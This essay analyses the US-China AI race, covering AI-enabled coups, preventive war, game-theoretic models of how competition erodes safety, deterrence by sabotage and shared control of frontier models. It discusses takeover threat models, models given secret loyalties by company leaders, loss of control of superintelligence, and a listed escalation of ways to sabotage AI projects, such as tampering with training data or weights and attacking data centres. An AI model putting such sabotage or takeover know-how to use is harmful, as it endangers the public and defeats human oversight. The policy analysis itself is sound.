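Political thinkers worried about relying on rulers' good intentions long before AI existed. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed American constitution by arguing that because neither the governed nor their governors are angels, a government must be able to control both the people and itself. He considered elections the main control on government, but wrote that experience had taught "the necessity of auxiliary precautions". The main precaution was to divide power among officials with rival interests, so that each would have a motive to resist if another tried to take too much.

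Madison's system of checks and balances needs officials who have ambitions of their own. An obedient AI system has no career to protect and no voters to please, so an executive branch staffed by such systems would contain far fewer people with a reason to resist. But Madison's argument fits poorly with the view that all states are equally dangerous. He believed that well-arranged institutions could make a government tolerable, and the United States has many more of the rival powers he relied on than China does.

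Modern republican theory, a tradition in political philosophy and not the ideology of the American party, holds that people are not free if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose master is kind and mostly leaves them alone. They are better off than the slaves of a cruel master, but they are not free, because their master could start whipping them tomorrow. The same goes for a colony whose imperial ruler rarely interferes. Republicans would therefore reduce the master's power rather than try to improve the master's character.

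*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) describes a person facing a set of open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. The person can go through any door, but only as long as the doorkeeper allows it.

A country with a decisive strategic advantage would be a doorkeeper for the rest of the world. Even if it had no chance of abusing this position, and so easily passed the 1% test, a republican like Pettit would still object. Pettit does not want to abolish the state, though any state strong enough to protect its citizens is also strong enough to dominate them. He wants institutions that guard against such domination. American elections and courts give Americans some of this protection, but people in India or Brazil cannot vote in those elections. Pettit has argued elsewhere that peoples, like individuals, should be free from one another's domination.

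The republican argument has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics think republican freedom is just a more obscure name for being reliably left alone. On that view, a superpower that reliably left others alone would not threaten their freedom. Domination also comes in degrees, so being dominated by one state can still be worse than being dominated by another. And states with nuclear weapons already have nearly unchecked power over many states without them. Republican theory explains why even a benevolent AI superpower would be objectionable, but it does not settle how much risk people should accept to avoid one.

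### Applying the argument to the United States and China

Some critics who apply these ideas to the two leading AI powers compare the two states rather than conclude that neither can be trusted. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, which the magazine Current Affairs published in reply to Amodei's January essay, argues that the United States is no more trustworthy than China. It then goes further and claims that China is "far more rational and trustworthy" in its dealings with other countries.

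The essay argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, while foreigners should care about whether it is aggressive. It lists American invasions, coups and threats, and finds nothing comparable in China's record. This comparison fairly challenges the assumption that a democratic country must be safe for foreigners. It is a weaker guide to how either country would behave with a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that has had less power has had fewer chances to abuse it. And if one government could impose its will everywhere, how it treats people under its control would matter to everyone.

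The essay calls for the United States to work with China and other powers through international institutions. Even someone who rejects its ranking and thinks America is somewhat safer could support this recommendation.

Others who distrust both countries are nearly indifferent to which one leads. They might still choose an American lead, particularly if they live in an allied country, but only as the less bad option. Some doubt that a new president would settle the matter, because much of American foreign policy stays the same from one administration to the next.

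Davidson and colleagues think a coup could happen in a democracy or an autocracy, and they do not rank the two countries. They think a coup would be especially serious in the leading AI power, currently the United States, because the coup's leaders might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

### The charge of false equivalence

Supporters of an American lead can reply that this argument treats two very different countries as if they were the same. Amodei's January essay is the best version of this reply, because he concedes so much to the critics. He ranks the actors that worry him, starting with the most serious: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He puts the Party first for much the same reasons as Anthropic's paper on 2028, and he expects the Chinese people to suffer most from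 its use of AI. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but can be attacked by.

Independent courts, contested elections and a free press make it harder for an American president to abuse AI, and China has no checks as strong. That is a good answer to the claim that the major powers are equally dangerous, but it does not show that any state can be trusted with frontier AI. Amodei does not claim otherwise, and has written that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding.

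AI could also change the ranking. If much of America's advantage comes from officials who would refuse illegal orders, then replacing them with AI would raise country A's 20% toward country B's 40%. But a dictator has few restraints apart from the need for loyal helpers, so AI might remove more of the restraint on Beijing than on Washington. The outcome depends partly on whether Congress and the courts adapt in time.

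Even if neither of two countries can be trusted with frontier AI, the difference between them can matter a great deal. A freer society is more likely to notice and correct its mistakes. For anyone who thinks AI could lock in the political order for centuries, this is a strong reason to prefer an American lead, although it does not make that lead safe.

### If someone will hold it anyway

Distrusting every state does not stop anyone from building AI. If American companies stopped tomorrow, Chinese companies would probably take the lead within a year. In the example, an American halt would raise the risk from 30% to 40%. If every available option exceeds a risk limit, people cannot use that limit to choose between them.

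This is a decisive objection to the United States giving up frontier AI on its own, but the threshold claim does not require that. It implies that winning is not enough and that a government should restrain itself as well as its rivals. Washington can limit both chip sales to China and what the president may do with AI, and Amodei asks for both. It is harder to find an arrangement that would bring every state under the limit, such as joint control or an agreement that each side could verify. If no such arrangement is feasible, the threshold claim may be true but change little about what governments should do.

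The objection also assumes that one state must end up with decisive power. Davidson and colleagues think that if many people had access to the most capable AI, they could keep one another in check, and that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous than several. If several American companies share the lead, anyone trying to seize power with one company's AI will face others with similar systems. If Washington merges the companies into one project, that protection disappears. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project for AI, after the programme that built the first atomic bomb. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

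Madison thought that rival interests could restrain power in all human affairs, and one could extend this idea to relations between countries. A China strong enough to resist the United States would limit what an American dictator could do abroad. This argument conflicts with Anthropic's wish for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic answers that near-equal rivals would cut corners on safety, so the disagreement is about whether a balance of power or a large lead is more dangerous.

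### Companies as the alternative

Someone who distrusts states also has to say who should hold frontier AI instead. Companies now hold most of it, and those companies could gain even more power if governments were weakened.

Amodei, who admits the subject is awkward for the head of an AI company, considers companies less dangerous than states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. A company that tried to build the tools of an AI dictatorship would usually be breaking the law, or at least behaving very suspiciously. But he warns that companies could use their products to manipulate an enormous number of users.

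Davidson and colleagues are more worried, and consider company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties because these leaders control the models before any government sees them. In one of their scenarios, a company automates its own workforce and then builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones and takes over the country.

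The argument about human helpers also applies to companies, perhaps sooner. Employees can resign, leak documents or refuse to build something, but AI companies have a strong incentive to automate the research those employees do. Executives also don't face voters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude promises that Claude will refuse improper requests from the company, which partly substitutes for these checks, but Anthropic can rewrite the document. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has criticised the use of the name "constitution" for this kind of document. A real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, whereas Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude.

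Companies therefore probably fail the same test as states, so distrust of governments is no reason to leave AI to companies. But governments cannot simply take over either, because a government that controlled every frontier model would have the power that critics fear most. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments and companies restrain each other. Governments would require companies to check their models for secret loyalties, companies would write limits on government use into their contracts, and armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, but it can change the law or threaten the supplier, so this balance would need courts that neither side controls.

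## The case that the race itself is the greater danger

Other critics worry less about who wins the race than about how it affects everyone. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this and will act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both assumptions are true, the race is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

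To benefit from winning, a country would have to build superintelligence without provoking a rival to attack, keep control of the system, and stop the few people in charge of it from taking over at home. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn of war and loss of control. Their third risk is that the United States might race and lose, and they discuss dictatorship only briefly.

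Katzke and Futerman think the United States can compete in AI, and try to stay ahead in technology generally, without racing to superintelligence. That distinction has become harder to draw since they wrote, because the companies that lead the ordinary competition are also trying to build superintelligence.

### Why a rival that expects to lose might attack first

A country that loses an ordinary arms race can recover by building more missiles, finding allies, or waiting for the other side to make mistakes. None of this would work after a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI. A state that expects to lose permanently therefore has a reason to attack before the leader gains that advantage.

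Nuclear weapons make this problem worse. The United States and China avoid war partly because each could still destroy the other's cities after absorbing a first strike. Superintelligence might end that protection, for example by finding hidden submarines and missile launchers or disabling them with cyberattacks. An American project close to success would then threaten the survival of the Chinese state, whatever Washington said about its intentions. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the same argument, describes Beijing's choice as one between permanent subordination and military action.

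Suppose Chinese leaders thought that waiting gave them a 20% chance of staying independent, and that a limited attack on American data centres gave them a 40% chance. If a failed attack would leave them no worse off than submission, they should attack, even though the attack would probably fail. They should also hurry, because an attack would be hopeless once the United States had superintelligence. American promises of restraint would not reassure them much, since nobody could enforce them later.

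Katzke and Futerman expect such an attack to be limited. China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. Taiwan is another possible target because it makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Beijing might move against the island if it believed those companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

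The leader has few good ways to avoid provoking an attack. It could hope that its rival does not understand what is at stake, but such a rival would not be racing in the first place. It could work in secret, but other governments can see large data centres and their power use, and Soviet spies learned a great deal about the far more secretive Manhattan Project. Or it could let its rival believe that the race might still be won, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

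Anthropic expects a large American lead to deter aggression, but building that lead could provoke China before the lead is large enough to deter it.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and strikes might not stop a rival's programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. The Soviet Union did not attack during the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In the example, nuclear retaliation could also make a failed attack much worse than submission.

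During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A planned Chinese strike on American data centres seems unlikely today, but it would become more likely if Chinese leaders came to share the beliefs of many American AI executives.

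War could also begin by accident. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might enter a crisis expecting to win. Military AI would leave commanders less time to think. These dangers exist even if a decisive advantage is impossible. Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke works, pointed out that both countries might race for such an advantage and never get it. They could end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons and occasional proxy wars.

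### Why racing makes it harder to keep control

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should worry more than other people about losing control of it. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

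The same expectation makes loss of control more likely. A system could give a decisive advantage only if it were far ahead of every other AI system, including those rivals were building. Such a lead would probably require extremely fast progress, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. Developers would have little time for testing, and methods that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next.

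Competition then shortens the time that remains. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert money and researchers from safety, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. According to The Cairo Review, Dario Amodei once shared this worry, warning in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

Aschenbrenner and Amodei answer that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety, and Amodei's pacing plan is an attempt to do so. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's version assumes the United States would reach superintelligence without China starting a war, and that the American government would care about safety once it got there. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. Their objection is a fair reason to doubt that a lead will make AI safe,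 but it does not show that a small lead would be safer than a large one.

A country that avoided both war and loss of control would still face the danger of an AI-enabled coup, which Davidson and colleagues describe. Katzke and Futerman think racing would make this danger worse. A crash programme would be fast and secret, so Congress, the courts and the public would have little chance to decide who should control the system before it existed.

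### A model of how competition erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competitors would give up to win. They considered several versions of the race, and the one in which all competitors know each other's capabilities fits the present rivalry best, because outsiders regularly test both countries' models.

Two teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

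Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a safe victory for the other side would be as bad as a disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed an attitude close to the latter.

Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by *D* and chooses safety level *s*. The trailing team has two options:

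- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap, it has to lower its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins and can expect about *s* − *D*.

The trailing team has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

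With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. If hostility falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster drops to 0.4. A leader more careful than this would lose. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, for example, the trailing team could win by choosing just under 0.5, which would be worth more to that team than the 0.4 it could expect from letting the leader win.

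The formula gives these probabilities of disaster for other values:

| Lead (*D*) | Hostility 1 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Hostility raises the risk because a team that fears its rival's victory will accept more danger to prevent it, and the leader then has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A bigger lead lowers the risk because the trailing team would have to be more reckless to catch up. This supports the argument that democracies should be far ahead of China. Doubling the lead reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the hostility.

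Some policies, however, change both the lead and the level of hostility. Suppose tighter chip controls raise the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise hostility from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the risk of disaster rises even though the lead has grown. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar spiral, in which American controls prompt China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Nobody can measure either quantity, so the formula cannot show whether chip controls make the race safer. But it does mean that supporters of the controls need to consider hostility as well as the lead.

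Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information can increase the danger. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. When two maximally hostile teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the probability of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% when both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With five teams, the probability rises from 80% to 83%. Closer tracking of rival laboratories might therefore make a race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

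### What the model leaves out

The trailing team in this model can respond only by cutting its own precautions. It cannot attack the leader, steal its work or sabotage its data centres, although some strategists would base deterrence on the threat of sabotage. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a large lead gives rivals an incentive to attack, such a lead is more dangerous than the model implies. Together, the two arguments suggest that teams cut precautions when the lead is small, and that a large lead might provoke war.

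The model also treats any AI that works as intended as a success. If the winner used it to set up a dictatorship, the losing team's hostility would reflect some of the damage, but the model would omit the harm to everyone else.

Several American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so the race has more than two sides. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the argument that rivalry with China largely explains the uncontrolled race among American companies, and that controlling it would require an agreement between the two countries. But the companies would compete for customers even without China.

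The model also assumes that a team can become safer only by slowing itself down. In reality, one side could share what it learns about safety with the other. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side in an AI race would gain if the other lost control of a superintelligent system, so both have a similar reason to share safety research.

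Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real teams may be unsure of each other's abilities, may not be equally hostile, and may adjust their precautions over time. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the risk, and its figure of 0.7 is not a real-world forecast.

### Would both sides rather stop?

A common reply is that a race may be terrible but unavoidable. If America and China would each do better by racing whatever the other did, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would race, and both would end up worse off than if they had both held back.

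Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.)

| What this state gets | If the other holds back | If the other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
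| By holding back | 10 | 0 |
| By racing | 2 | 1 |

These numbers determine how much trust a state would need. Suppose *p* is the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, about 11%. The worse a race would be, the less certain each state needs to be that the other will hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

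The conclusion depends heavily on the 2 in the table. If a government were confident it could control superintelligence, and valued being the only one to have it at 12 instead of 2, it would race even if it were sure the other side would not. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states mainly want security and that winning a race would be dangerous for the winner too. People who want the United States to race often reject at least one of those assumptions.

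Fear alone can also start a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing looks like the smaller risk. If it put the chance of China building one at only 5%, it would hold back. So it matters a great deal whether American beliefs about China are correct.

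### How much of the race is talk?

Many American officials and executives believe that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues that American companies, not China, are in this race. He has written elsewhere that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from US-associated actors, who built and promoted it. Rendall and colleagues quote this judgement and largely agree with it.

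Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* investigates who spread the idea of an AI race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

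Companies have used the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should stop selling advanced chips to China in order to win, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Transformer's evidence that companies profit from the idea of a race is strong, but it does not show that the idea is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. The article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view. In its favour, it includes its own main funder among the organisations that shaped American policy.

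Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for similar ideas in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, reading the testimony and grouping statements by theme. One recurring theme, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies build AI that reflects American values, and that heavy regulation would be foreign to those values or threaten the country's lead. The largest group of witnesses came from technology companies, and senators from the Democratic majority repeated the theme.

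Leach concludes that senators took this idea from the industry, but her examples do not establish that. She quotes Senator Chris Coons worrying at the first hearing about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party, but the executive she quotes warning against "the Chinese model" did not speak until the fifth. Altman did warn senators in May 2023 that regulation could let China move faster, as Mateusz notes, so companies may have had some influence. But senators had many other reasons to worry about China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews academic and policy writing and attributes the idea largely to governments and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security.

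The idea of an AI race affects policy, wherever it came from. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). The idea can also affect China. The Trump administration released its AI plan in July 2025, during a conference in Shanghai, and opened it by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life much harder for people in China arguing for safety rules. If American leaders keep saying that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, Chinese leaders may eventually believe them and begin the race that Americans think is already under way.

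### The reply that China is competing too

Many people in Washington reject this account. The Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI dominance as "a geopolitical race for control", and that the United States must advance as quickly as possible.

Chinese plans and public statements give this reply some support. In 2017, seven years before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays, the Chinese government issued a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which makes the Z.ai models, have all said they want to build AGI.

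Chinese military thinking is also competitive, with "intelligentization" as its goal. But Chinese strategists also write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which, according to Katzke and Futerman, depends on the United States and China remaining vulnerable to each other. A government that holds this view would probably not accept an American attempt to make China's nuclear deterrent useless.

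Critics of the race story can accept most of this. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin agrees that the competition is real but questions whether there is a point after which the winner's advantage becomes permanent. Mateusz finds a lot of Chinese talk about leading in AI and using it to gain economic, political and military power, but points out that this is not the same as seeking world domination.

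China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is mainly about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not gathered the country's compute into one large project, as a state determined to build superintelligence first might do. Transformer adds that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones, but this is weaker evidence, because they have less money and American controls limit the chips they can buy. A secret programme also might not appear in public documents.

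The evidence suggests that China is more likely competing hard for economic and military strength than racing to superintelligence. But its aims could change quickly. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so China's government would not be starting from nothing if it decided to race.

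## Proposals that do not rely on a trustworthy state

Nuclear deterrence never required the United States and the Soviet Union to trust each other, and their arms treaties included ways to check compliance. Under similar proposals for AI, governments could threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, share control of the most capable systems, or agree on limits that each side can verify. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had announced little more than talks about AI's risks.

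### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and harm everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that rivals would therefore disable such a project before it finished, and that a state expecting this would have little reason to start one. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because neither would survive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies AI developers and the US military.

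A rival could respond in increasingly aggressive steps:

1. Its spies read a developer's internal messages and break into employees' phones to learn what the project is doing.
2. Its hackers or paid insiders secretly tamper with the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres with cyberweapons, for example by shutting down their cooling or power, or deletes the developer's code.
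4. It bombs data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. It attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. At best, the threat alone would delay superintelligence and discourage attempts to dominate the world, without years of treaty negotiations and without either side having to believe the other's promises.

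*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects would need upkeep. It recommends that each government make clear in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project, so that its rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that developers build large data centres far from cities and that states agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers.

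This advice conflicts with the case for an American lead. Parrack wants developers to spend time on security so that China cannot steal their models. Hendrycks and colleagues want enough security to stop terrorists, but they think keeping out a superpower would take years and make escalation more likely. Keeping one out would also drive away talent, because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

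MAIM would also not protect people whose own government uses AI against them. It protects states from one another, and a dictatorship that never threatened its neighbours would have no reason to fear sabotage.

### Could rivals see a bid for dominance and stop it in time?

Rivals can easily find the largest data centres by satellite. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues add that one unknown flaw in the iPhone, or in the workplace messaging app Slack, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

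It is harder to know what a data centre is doing. The same chips can run a chatbot for customers one week and thousands of automated AI researchers the next, with no new construction for a satellite to photograph. Davidson's estimate suggests that progress could also be very fast once AI takes over AI research.

Suppose a project then needs only four months to gain a decisive lead. A rival that takes two months to notice and one to prepare an attack has a month to spare, but a rival that takes four months to notice is too late. A nervous government would therefore want to act sooner and on weaker evidence, when the project might still be harmless.

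The warning sign is also harder to recognize than a missile launch, because AI can take over research gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish today's AI-assisted research from fully autonomous research, which they consider far more dangerous. A company could move from one to the other over many months, and even its own staff might disagree about when that happened.

Stopping a project is also harder than delaying it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restart after an attack, and they can store the finished weights in several places. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme but did not end it. The United States could also move work from a damaged site more easily than China could, because it has much more compute.

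Secret sabotage is a poor deterrent too. Training often goes wrong by itself, so tampering is easy to hide, but a victim that blames a software bug has no reason to change its plans. If both sides announce that they are ready to sabotage each other, they may suspect an attack behind every failed training run.

MAIM might discourage a government from openly starting a crash programme in one huge data centre. It would work much less well against companies that improve their models a little every month, which is how the United States has built its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the incentive to attack first that Katzke and Futerman consider one of the main dangers of a race. Whether MAIM prevents a race or starts a war depends on governments judging one another's projects correctly, which they would have little practice doing.

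### How a leading state could reassure others

A country in the lead could instead try to make its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They discuss the US government even though companies build the models, partly because rivals may see little difference between the two. Research they cite found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

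Promises are hard to believe in this situation because a superpower that gains a decisive strategic advantage might no longer care about punishments that would deter it today, and a president who means to keep a promise may have a successor who does not.

Patell and Guest use game theory to compare ways of making a promise credible. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating China, while a restrained one would gain nothing. China doesn't know which kind it faces, and it will launch a preventive war unless it is reassured. That war would lower the American payoff by 20.

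A public promise works if the United States would face a penalty of at least 100 for breaking it, because even an aggressive government would then keep it. That is a very large penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country benefited, and other countries might be too weak to punish the United States.

Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not work. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120 to avoid the war and keep its chance to gain 100. It would match any payment a restrained government would make, so China would learn nothing from the payment.

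A deposit is more promising, because the United States would lose it only by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to fight the host and the rival at once. The main difficulty is choosing the size of the deposit, since an amount that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country made rich by AI.

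Other measures would be easier to start with:

- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could limit the president's power to hide covert operations from most of its members.
- The Pentagon could give more members of Congress access to information about secret weapons developed with AI.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
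- Presidents could appoint military and political leaders with a record of using force sparingly.

The changes in Congress, which would require a president to consult it before attacking another country, would also leave the president a little less free to misuse AI in other ways. More speculatively, engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or systems that lock a country's own military data centres if it strikes first. Both would depend on sensors that neither side could fool.

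Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders would attack only if they saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would crush them. Suppose they also see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it against them. Multiplying these gives 15%, so they would attack. If American measures reduced the 60% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5%, and they would wait.

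But the most convincing measures are the least likely to be adopted. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything as drastic as the deposit today, and they are not sure it should. Weaker measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead Beijing to think such weapons were close.

### Shared control

The leading powers could build and run the most capable AI together instead of promising restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and compare it to the Baruch Plan of 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its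 bombs first and refused to surrender its own veto, so the plan failed. The members of a joint AI project would likewise have to agree on what each hands over and when.

The members would also have to decide who votes on the project's actions and who holds the keys needed to run the model or shut it down. Cryptographers can split a key among five holders, for example, so that any three can use it together but two cannot.

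Suppose five countries hold one key each. As with country A in the earlier example, each has a 20% chance of supporting an abuse of the system. Each also has an 80% chance of approving an action that is really needed, such as releasing a defence against a cyberattack. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Keys needed | Chance that enough holders support an abuse | Chance that enough holders approve a needed action |
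| --- | --- | --- |
| One country decides alone | 20% | 80% |
| Three of five | 6% | 94% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 74% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring three keys makes both abuse and failure to take needed action less likely than trusting one country does. Requiring four brings the chance of abuse below the 1% limit used earlier, but the group would then fail to approve about a quarter of the actions it needed to take. If all five were required, it would usually be unable to act.

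The benefit depends on the countries deciding independently. If three of them always followed the same ally, a three-key rule would leave that ally in sole control, and the chance of abuse would return to 20%. The government hosting the computers could also send soldiers into the building while the model was running and take the weights, whatever the voting rules. Shared off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a way to make MAIM more stable, may therefore be more practical than shared permission to run a model, although they would not stop a host from copying the weights.

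A world body with its own superintelligence might not be trustworthy either. Its officials could use AI to do the work of the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation governments normally need. No rival project could resist them, the people they governed could not vote them out, and some of the member governments would be unelected. On Pettit's republican view, people would be unfree because they would depend on the agency's goodwill. To keep its monopoly, the agency would have to stop everyone else from building comparable systems, which would require inspectors and force in every country with enough chips.

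A weaker agency could inspect AI projects without building any AI of its own, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material. It would be much less dangerous but would have little power over the countries that matter most. The nuclear agency refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

This trade-off is probably unavoidable, because an agency strong enough to overrule the United States and China could also threaten everyone else. Shared inspections and off-switches look more achievable than a shared laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in an American one.

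### What other countries could do

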